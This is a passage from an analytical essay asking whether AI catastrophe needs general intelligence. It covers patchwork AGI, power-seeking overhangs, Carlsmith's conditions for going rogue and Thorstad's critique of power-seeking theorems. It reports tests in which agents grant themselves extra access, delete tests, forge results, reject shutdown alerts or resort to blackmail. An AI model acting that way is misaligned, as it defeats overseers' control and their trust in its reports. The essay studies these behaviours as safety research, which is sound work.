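The same proposal deliberately ignores whether an AI has access to the outside world, because someone could always connect it later, just as dynamite is dangerous even when nobody is holding a match. Critics object that dynamite has its full explosive power when it leaves the factory, whereas a learning system might become dangerous only through long interaction with the world. If they are right, restricting an AI's access could stop it from acquiring some dangerous abilities, and testing the isolated system would not show which ones it might later acquire.

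### What a human helper changes

*Minimum Viable Exterminator*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to describe the least capable AI that could kill everyone. The AI would have to devise a method, carry it out in the real world, and keep extermination as a lasting goal. The post argues that a narrow scientific model could be enough to devise the method, and that a moderately capable agent could operate the model and persuade people to do the physical work. Neither component would have the whole capability profile, as with the novice's two tools in the earlier worked example.

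The post acknowledges that its argument assumes a small team of human experts could already do the same in principle, which its author does not claim the expertise to judge. It also concedes that persuading people to help may be harder than it sounds. It puts the chance that a system short of AGI succeeds at well below 1%, but argues that a great many agents will be running. Someone who rolls a billion-sided die a hundred million times has about a 10% chance of rolling a one at least once.

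The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the attempts are independent. If all the agents run on the same few models, and those models lack a necessary skill, a hundred million attempts will fail for the same reason. The post also predicts that less capable systems will try and fail first, which would give people some warning.

Readers objected in the comments that the post's conditions were too strict. If a human user wants to cause the harm, the AI doesn't have to be an agent, act in the world or have any goal. It only has to help the user form a plan that works. Most of the reasons for thinking the AI must be broadly capable then no longer apply. But this argument is about misuse, and it depends on whether lack of knowledge is what stops would-be attackers.

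The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) thinks the fundamental danger is the power of knowledge. He argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI that was purely a tool would greatly speed up our understanding of the world, and that deep understanding always gives people power to do harm as well as good. Relativity and quantum mechanics were crucial to much of modern medicine, materials and computing, but they also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

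In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen complains that many people dismiss the danger because they find rogue AI implausible. He would rather ask whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people. Bostrom calls the idea that such a recipe exists the vulnerable world hypothesis. If it is true, AI might quickly uncover a recipe that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find.

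Nielsen fears that AI could supply the competence that groups seeking the apocalypse have lacked. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders set out to bring it about. By the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Its several chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people but fell far short of its leaders' aim.

Nielsen's argument does not require rogue AI, but it does assume a broadly capable system, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that can also act in the physical world. One can extend his reasoning to narrow systems, since a system that understood a single dangerous field could find a recipe for catastrophe in that field. The extended argument is weaker, because the narrow system would not help anyone build what it had found. Nielsen notes that at least two people have drawn up plausible designs for home-made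 nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that institutions will cope, as they did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. Authorities can control equipment, screen orders and investigate suspicious groups, and they will have AI to help them. He accepts that this will work well in the short term, but doubts whether institutions can keep up if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. The answer would be much the same for a broad system as for a narrow one.

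### Why a takeover might need a general system

The argument that catastrophe requires generality is much stronger when no person is knowingly helping the AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs goals, a sufficient range of possible actions, and intelligence, which includes knowledge, and that removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. They judge that narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer, are unlikely to have the general knowledge they would need to escape human control.

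Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest a way to build such systems. A safe general model with no goals of its own could generate data from one chosen field to train a narrow AI. If the field did not teach skills such as persuasion and hacking, the narrow AI could not escape "by itself", even if it was superhuman at its job. This safety depends on which skills the AI lacks, not simply on how few it has. An agent that was superhuman only at hacking would be narrow, but it would have one of the skills they want to leave out.

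They allow two exceptions. A narrow agent might work with other agents whose skills complement its own, or it might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. They also don't claim that restricting an AI in this way prevents misuse, and they warn that people could use even their own proposed AI, which has no goals, to design weapons.

Sceptics of AI takeover make a related argument. All complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots, so AI will probably have flaws too. Training removes the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its job and leaves others in place, much as Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did not affect his chess. Taking over the world would involve many tasks outside the AI's job, against opponents who control the resources and can delete it. The AI could not calculate some steps in advance, so it would have to experiment, which takes time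 and could expose it. An AI that excels at its job but has flaws elsewhere would probably fail at some point.

This argument assumes that the skills needed to seize power lie outside the AI's job. But companies want AI that can plan strategy, persuade people, secure computers and run large organisations, which is much closer to seizing power than chess is. The sceptics answer that hardly any human excels at all of these. As with the steps of an attack, an AI is much more likely to have every skill if the skills are correlated. General-purpose models have often improved at many tasks at once, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3, so human careers may be a poor guide to which skills an AI will combine. Specialised AI systems working for humans might still beat a generalist at each task.

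Even if the sceptics are right about takeover, their argument may still allow for a catastrophe. They expect failed rebellions to serve as warnings that lead governments to tighten controls and fund more safety research. In one version, a flawed AI kills ten million people before anyone stops it, which is a catastrophe by Sotala's definition. The argument also does little to rule out misuse, because an AI skilled in only one field can stay within that field if it has a human partner.

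*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The essay compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, which means that a system can carry out any possible computation, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this standard cannot do some computations, however long it runs.

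Ruthenis then argues that an agent acting in the world has to simplify it, because the world is too big to fit inside the agent's mind. For example, the agent might think about a market instead of each of its traders. Markets follow different rules from individual traders, just as a ball follows different rules from its particles. Since the agent can't know in advance which kinds of things it will have to understand, Ruthenis concludes that it must be able to model anything, and that this ability is general intelligence.

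The argument's weak step is inferring that an agent must be able to model anything because it cannot know in advance what it will need to model. Animals act in the same open world without understanding markets, and people achieve ambitious goals without understanding quantum mechanics. An agent has to model whatever it must deal with to reach its goal, which may be much less than everything.

Ruthenis argues that language models lack general intelligence and only fit new details into patterns they learned in training, but that these patterns cover almost every abstraction known to humanity. If so, a system without general intelligence might carry out any plan that used only familiar ideas. A defender of the view that catastrophe requires generality could reply that people would resist, which would create situations that were new to the system. This is plausible for a long struggle over power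 but less so for a single attack, and in either case a human accomplice could do the adapting. The theory is also hard to test because, as Ruthenis accepts, it is very difficult to tell from the outside whether a system short of superintelligence has general intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI weak enough to be safe could not perform a "pivotal act", meaning one that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. He thinks someone has to perform such an act because he expects several groups to become able to build AGI, and one careless group could destroy the world. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he says he does not recommend it. He argues that any AI able to do something so drastic would itself be dangerous.

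Even if preventing a catastrophe requires a powerful or general system, causing one may not, because a protector has to stop every dangerous project in the world, while a destroyer may need to succeed only once. One of the dangerous systems in *AGI Ruin* needs fairly few skills, since it only has to break into other computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. Critics also question whether protection requires such a powerful or general system. They suggest that an AI might be clever enough to write a textbook on keeping future AI safe, which human experts would check, without being clever enough to deceive those experts.

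Yudkowsky further argues that the best methods for solving the problems we care about also work on problems we would rather AI did not solve. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If dangerous skills are like this, a system that became good enough at one would pick up others and would not stay narrow for long.

Driving cars of different colours takes the same skill, but predicting the shape of a protein has little in common with deceiving an engineer. Programs became superhuman at chess and protein prediction without acquiring other skills. The claim that one skill brings others is more plausible for open-ended work such as inventing new technology, which involves planning, learning and solving unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky's case also rests more on how powerful a system is than on whether it counts as AGI. According to a review in Lawfare, he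 and Nate Soares avoid that term in their later book because people disagree so much about its meaning.

### Generality spread over several systems

A group of AI systems could be general even if none of its members was. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a model in which superintelligent abilities come from coordinating many services, each limited to its own task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), arguing that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills.

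They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do so alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour patchworks of specialised agents, because a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared technical standards already let agents find each other and exchange work. A patchwork might grow gradually as agents with new skills joined, or suddenly become much more capable if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another.

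It is unclear from the example how narrow the parts can be. The agent that divides up the work has to understand what a financial report requires, choose suitable helpers and notice when a result makes no sense. If it is a language model, it already has broad abilities. Tomašev and colleagues also count agents as specialised when they differ in their tools or scaffolding, so several "specialists" could be copies of one general model. Such a patchwork would show that generality need not lie in a single agent, but not that a collection of narrow systems like AlphaFold could become general. Those systems would need something else to connect them, such as a person, an organisation or a market.

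Some takeover sceptics also expect the most capable AI to be a team of specialists, but they find this reassuring. They compare it to a relay race in which the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner would beat the best triathlete. Similarly, a manager program of modest ability could direct superhuman specialists, and its owners could easily replace it if it misbehaved. This works when somebody owns the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about a patchwork that forms spontaneously among agents belonging to many different people, where nobody could replace the manager and the patchwork may go unnoticed.

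Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that it would be rational for two AI systems to cooperate at humans' expense if this made their goals easier to achieve, even if nobody had programmed them to collude. An agent good at hacking and another good at persuasion might together do what neither could alone.

Collusion requires more of its members than a patchwork does, because each needs goals of its own and enough understanding of its situation to see what it would gain from a deal. A protein-prediction program has neither, so it could not collude, though an agent that did understand the situation could use it as a tool. In a patchwork, harm could come from how the parts interact, without any agent intending it. *Distributional AGI Safety* compares such groups to corporations, which can do things that no employee could do alone, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that AI agents will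 increasingly operate as "group agents".

Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that hires human experts for specialised jobs, or for physical work the agents cannot do. They still count the group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, because the agents set the objectives. The people hired might not know what the whole project is for. A missing skill would then offer less protection than the arguments about savants assume, if the agents could pay someone who had it and explain what they wanted without arousing suspicion.

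Testing each model separately would not reveal what the group could do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies this gap between verifying individual agents and assuring the safety of the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no member can complete alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. They also suggest tracking how fast the abilities of such groups are growing, because a patchwork could become general gradually, with no clear threshold.

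## The idea of a power-seeking overhang

AI researchers call an unused ability an "overhang" when one further change could release much of it at once. In the best-known case, the world already has a large stock of chips when someone discovers how to build a highly capable AI, so that person can run many copies immediately. A power-seeking overhang would be the gap between what a system could do to gain power and what its present agency and propensities lead it to do. The phrase has no settled source or standard definition, but two forum posts describe closely related ideas.

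*The Agency Overhang*, written in 2023 soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, argued that language models were already superhuman at many short mental tasks but could hardly carry out a complex plan. It warned that developers might close this gap within weeks or months, through new training methods or better scaffolding, and that people might underestimate how quickly a fairly harmless system could become extremely dangerous. Hobbyists were already trying to close the gap with programs such as AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 write its own prompts in a loop.

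*LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a 2024 post, describes a case where the unused ability and the agency belong to different systems. Language models were getting good at planning and forecasting but had no goals of their own. An agent built later could consult them, so it would have good plans from the start even if it was a poor planner itself.

The posts recommend different remedies. *The Agency Overhang* proposed that developers stop training more powerful models, because each one widens the gap, and study agency in weak models first. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* suggested speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that the first capable agents would have little to draw on. A reader replied that society should ban goal-maximising agents and keep the tools, noting that it has managed to do without human clones. Companies have since sold agents built on their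 most capable models.

### Three gaps

Three gaps can separate a model's knowledge from power-seeking behavior. A model has a planning gap if it can't turn what it knows into plans. For example, it may answer questions about banking, law and computer networks but be unable to combine the answers into a workable scheme. It has an execution gap if it can plan but can't sustain action, as when it writes a good plan but loses track of it after fifty steps. These two make up the agency gap, because agency includes both planning and execution. A model has an inclination gap if it is able to seek power but doesn't tend to. Better training or scaffolding could close the agency gap. The inclination gap would close if the system's goals changed, if its situation made power more attractive, or if someone told it to seek power.

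A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the order of events matters. Suppose that a system can use its knowledge only as far as its agency allows, and the reverse:

usable capability = the lower of knowledge and agency

If knowledge is at 8 and agency is at 2, usable capability is 2. If agency then rises to 7, usable capability also rises to 7. If knowledge were only 3, the same increase in agency would raise usable capability only from 2 to 3.

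An increase in agency has a larger effect when a system has broad knowledge. Suppose a general model has knowledge of 8 in biology, hacking, persuasion and finance, while a specialised one has 9 in biology and 1 in the rest. When agency rises from 2 to 7, the general model goes from 2 to 7 in all four fields, but the specialised one only in biology. Breadth that a system gains early therefore makes a later change in its agency or goals more dangerous, because the system already has more ways to gain power. A specialised tool can also have unused ability, which a malicious user could release by supplying the agency and the inclination.

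The rule is crude. An agent with a web browser can look up what it doesn't know, so its knowledge might not stay at 3 for long, and the breadth it starts with would then matter less. Planning also depends on knowing how the world works, so knowledge and agency probably rise together to some extent. Inclination also can't be added as a third number in the formula, because a system that rarely seeks power may still use its full ability when it does.

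### How far agency has grown

The best-known measurements of agency come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task about six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human task time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

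By this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times as long, or about eight doublings in three years, one every four and a half months. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set of tasks.

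*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update METR published in November, includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

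The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take, though people often misread them as how long an agent can work alone. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything a person does in two hours. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires know as little about each task's background as a new employee would, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work.

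The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same.

### Whether the agency gap closed gradually

This steady climb does not look like an overhang, even one that developers used up bit by bit. *The Agency Overhang* warned of a transition within weeks or months, but this one has taken more than three years, and many models along the way gave people notice of what was coming. Scaffolding also did not suddenly turn GPT-4 into a powerful agent. METR tests models inside scaffolds, and GPT-4 still managed only tasks of a few minutes.

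But a rising horizon doesn't show that the gap between knowledge and agency has narrowed, because newer models also know more and write better code. In the invented numbers, agency might have risen from 2 to 7. If knowledge stayed at 8, most of the overhang is gone. If knowledge also rose, from 3 to 8, the gap is as wide as before and there was never much of an overhang. The horizon would rise in both cases. A better test would keep one model's knowledge fixed and improve only its scaffolding or its training in long tasks. A large jump in its horizon would then show that the model already had unused ability.

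Progress that is gradual on METR's chart can also feel sudden to someone guarding against a particular threat. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. In that year, about as long as a government needs to draft a rule, an AI's chance of completing a project that takes an expert eight days would go from very low to even.

Some of the agency gap clearly remains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks requiring judgement in METR's November update. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for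 right answers. This is harder to do when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right, such as when choosing a research direction.

Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' real research than METR's chart suggests. He says the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. If he is right, today's models have a great deal of knowledge that they can't yet use in messy settings. This is reassuring about the present, but it also means that the unused ability is larger than the chart implies, and that a method for training judgement could release a lot of it.

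### What would make an AI seek power

The three properties in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* leave open whether a system would have any reason to seek power. In a later essay, Carlsmith admits he was too vague about incentives and sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways nobody intended.

- Agency: the AI can make and carry out plans, its behaviour in the case at hand really does come from planning, it sticks to its plans, and the plans it considers include ones for going rogue.
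- Motivation: the AI cares at least partly about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period for power to be worth having. An agent that must finish a coding task in ten minutes has no time to steal computing power, however useful it would be.
- Incentives: going rogue looks better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already plan, follow their plans and care about outcomes, at least weakly. He finds it harder to tell whether they consider rogue plans or care about a distant enough future. Either way, he expects developers to build agents that meet most of the agency and motivation conditions, because a good assistant or employee has to meet them. Programs as narrow as AlphaGo or AlphaFold don't meet the agency conditions, because they lack the strategic awareness to consider a rogue plan.

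He is much less sure about incentives. They depend on how satisfied the AI is with its best ordinary option, how much it wants the power (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying (inhibition), how much it would mind failing, and how likely it is to succeed. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to go on the run, and who has an even chance of failing or getting caught. He doesn't give a formula, but one can write the comparison roughly as

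chance of success × (ambition − inhibition) − chance of failure × aversion to failure > satisfaction

In an invented example, ambition is 10, inhibition is 4, aversion to failure is 8 and satisfaction is 1. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8, or −1, and the AI behaves. With a 90% chance, the left side is 4.6 and the AI goes rogue, although its motives haven't changed. The threshold is a chance of about 64%, so an AI that becomes more capable could cross it without any warning in its earlier behaviour. If inhibition were 10, the AI would never go rogue, however good its chances.

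Carlsmith says the classic argument for AI takeover mostly leaves out this comparison because it assumes a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failing and can probably find a route that avoids its inhibitions, so even a slight use for power would be enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is difficult, the argument needs much more detail. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Ruling the world would let them make extra sure of the paperclip, but if taking over required a month of hacking and construction work away from home, they would stay with their family.

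### Thorstad's criticism

Many researchers have tried to show on more general grounds that AI will tend to seek power. Their starting point is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money or staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power an agent has in a given state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

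power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over possible goals of (best achievable total reward − reward for the present state)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives later rewards relative to immediate ones. Turner and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, states that leave more options open give an agent more power for most goals, and that it is usually best to move towards them. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep a choice among nine other final states. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it will avoid shutdown nine times out of ten. The theorem applies to perfectly optimal agents, not trained ones, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might start to seek power on a large scale.

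The philosopher David Thorstad first criticized the theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), and widened his criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). He distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

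He also invents a counterexample, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's logic most agents should want to go there. If they would, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then we can learn little about what an agent wants by counting states, and the argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

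Thorstad's deepest objection concerns the word "most". The theorem counts goals by shuffling rewards among the possible outcomes, but nobody picks an AI's goals that way. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The many other crimes he could commit against her don't make his harmlessness a matter of luck, because his upbringing made him unlikely to want to commit them. Training might do the same for an AI. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* repeats a similar point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but we can't infer from this whether a particular car will work. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's goals that reliably.

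Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish the argument for catastrophe. His case that training will succeed is weaker. His main evidence is that language models understand morality well. He reports asking GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do as an agent with tools, a difficult task and nobody watching closely.

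### Tests of what agents do

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested agents in roughly that position. They put seven models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance tasks. An agent could complete each task honestly, but it could also take more than the task required, for instance by giving itself permanent access while setting up an account for someone else. Some agents learned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, some that people would review their work for shortcuts, some both and some neither. Each model did a run of ten tasks ten times under each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

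A language model judge flagged power-seeking in 1.8% of the tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51 flagged cases. After this correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the Gemini cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, since the model tended to start tasks it had not yet been given. The threat of termination did not raise the average rate, which was 2% with neither message and 1% with the threat alone.

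As a check, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a run contains ten tasks, but the contrast is a small, concrete case of an inclination gap: the model could do these things but seldom did them unless told to.

The low rates also leave out some behaviour that might count as power-seeking. Partway through, the researchers sent some agents a security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately, as resistance to changes of goal, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. However, the alert arrived as a user's message, and the agents said it might be a trick, as a security-minded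 administrator might too.

Other experiments put models under much more pressure. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models had to choose between failing at a task and succeeding through a harmful act such as blackmail. They "consistently chose harm over failure", according to *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Critics reasonably call such scenarios contrived. Real situations rarely offer only two options, and a model may treat a story with such a convenient opportunity for blackmail as fiction or as a test. The result shows that models will do serious harm under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. *SysAdmin* is more natural and so a better guide to everyday conduct, but its tasks lasted at most 25 turns, and Azarm and colleagues note that power-seeking may take days or weeks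 to develop.

### Whether today's mild behaviour is reassuring

People who worry about power-seeking AI have long had an explanation for its absence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggested that the models of the time might not be capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* gave a similar reply to people who were reassured by harmless chatbots, saying that the traditional warnings were about agents, which chatbots were not.

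That explanation has become weaker as agents have improved. Claude Opus 4.6 completed at least three quarters of its tasks in *SysAdmin*, the best result of the seven, yet its rate of power-seeking was only about 1%. Thorstad would expect this, because he argues that capable models trained on a very wide range of text misunderstand their goals less often than the simple game-playing agents in the standard examples of AI going wrong. If defenders of the worry accept every bad result as confirmation but explain away every good one, no evidence could count against their view.

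Some details in *SysAdmin* suggest the opposite. Agents sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of tasks that took five turns or fewer, though confusion may explain part of the difference. Grok 4 Fast behaved best largely because it gave up early. It never looked at the files that contained the tests, so it had no chance to cheat on them, while more persistent models deleted a test or forged the results. Developers are working to make models more persistent.

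So it matters why a model behaves well. In terms of Carlsmith's comparison, a model that holds back because it finds lying or stealing unacceptable can be expected to keep holding back when its chances of success improve, but one that holds back because it would probably fail can be expected to stop. Both would behave the same way in any test where power is hard to get. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give models an opportunity to gain power that seems easy and safe, and the models would have to believe it was real. Even good results would apply only to the model as tested, since further training can change a model's goals, sometimes well beyond the subject of the training, and so can new instructions.

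## How broad language models are and whether they combine fields

The more fields a model knows well, the more it could do if it later became more agentic. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers give to many models, provide some evidence of how many fields today's models cover, but it is harder to test whether a model can combine knowledge from those fields.

### Exams in a hundred subjects

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, most of them at graduate level or on very specialised points, in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and rejected those that the leading models of the time could answer, so early scores were low by design. Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a public ranking, puts Claude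 Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%.

A total like this is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems, because 41% of the original questions are about mathematics. But a model that answered all of those correctly would still have to get more than a third of the other questions right to reach 61.4%, so the leading models must be capable in other subjects too. The exam is less reliable in some of the sciences that matter most for misuse. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers confirmed part of this finding and said they would keep revising the questions.

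Answering short questions correctly is different from doing a job. Agents' Last Exam tests models on long professional tasks in 55 fields, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, which was 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but the score suggests that models have some practical competence across many occupations and still fail at much of the work.

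### A profile of ten abilities

Another way to measure breadth is to compare an AI with one person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

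| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored worst on storing long-term memories, which means learning continually from recent experience, such as remembering a user's correction in later conversations. It also did no better than GPT-4 at retrieving what it had learned, which includes not making things up. These scores are dated, because developers have released many stronger models since GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website.

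Agents can partly make up for the memory gap by writing notes and reading them back. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI argues that language models still seem unable to form new hunches about information they encounter while working. A reader replied that a developer can later retrain the model on everything it has accumulated, which lets it make much deeper connections than notes do. Weak memory would matter a lot for a system trying to run a long project by itself, but very little for an expert asking a model one hard question.

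How general a model looks under *A Definition of AGI* also depends on the scoring. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a response to that paper, points out that the total is an average, so strength in one ability can offset a complete lack of another. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would instead give GPT-5 a zero, because at least one of its scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring a model to match an educated adult in every ability, which GPT-5 fails to do whatever its average. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose comparing AI systems with people on a different set of ten faculties.

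The profile leaves out most of what makes a language model a polymath, because Hendrycks and colleagues test what well-educated people commonly know and deliberately exclude specialised professional knowledge. A model that knew immunology, tax law and Sanskrit as well as experts would earn no extra points. So a model could score 57% in total and still know more fields than any human, and the total is weak evidence of whether a system has the particular abilities that a catastrophe would require.

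### One number for many tests

Suppose a teacher gives a class tests in ten subjects. If the pupils who do well in one subject also do well in most of the others, the teacher can predict much of each pupil's scores from a single number. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to "general intelligence", or g. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding such numbers. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between pupils as possible.

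The result depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. In the simplest case, where every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r,

share of variation explained by one number = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five unrelated tests, one number explains only a fifth of the variation. If each pair has a correlation of 0.71, it explains 77%.

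*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, treating the models like pupils taking tests. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. For those 19, one number per model explained 90% of the variation in scores. The usual figure for people is 40–60%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and found about 66%.

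Part of this pattern reflects general progress, since newer models do better than older ones across the tests. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each test rose over time, and found that a model ahead of the trend on one test was usually ahead on the others. With the trend removed, the average correlation fell only to 0.71, and one number still explained 77% of the variation, as the formula predicts.

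The pattern may be weakening. On four tests, one number explained 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension is emerging that separates models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling many facts, but he accepts that four models are too few to establish this. The drop could also be due to saturation, because once most models get nearly everything right on a test, the remaining differences are largely noise.

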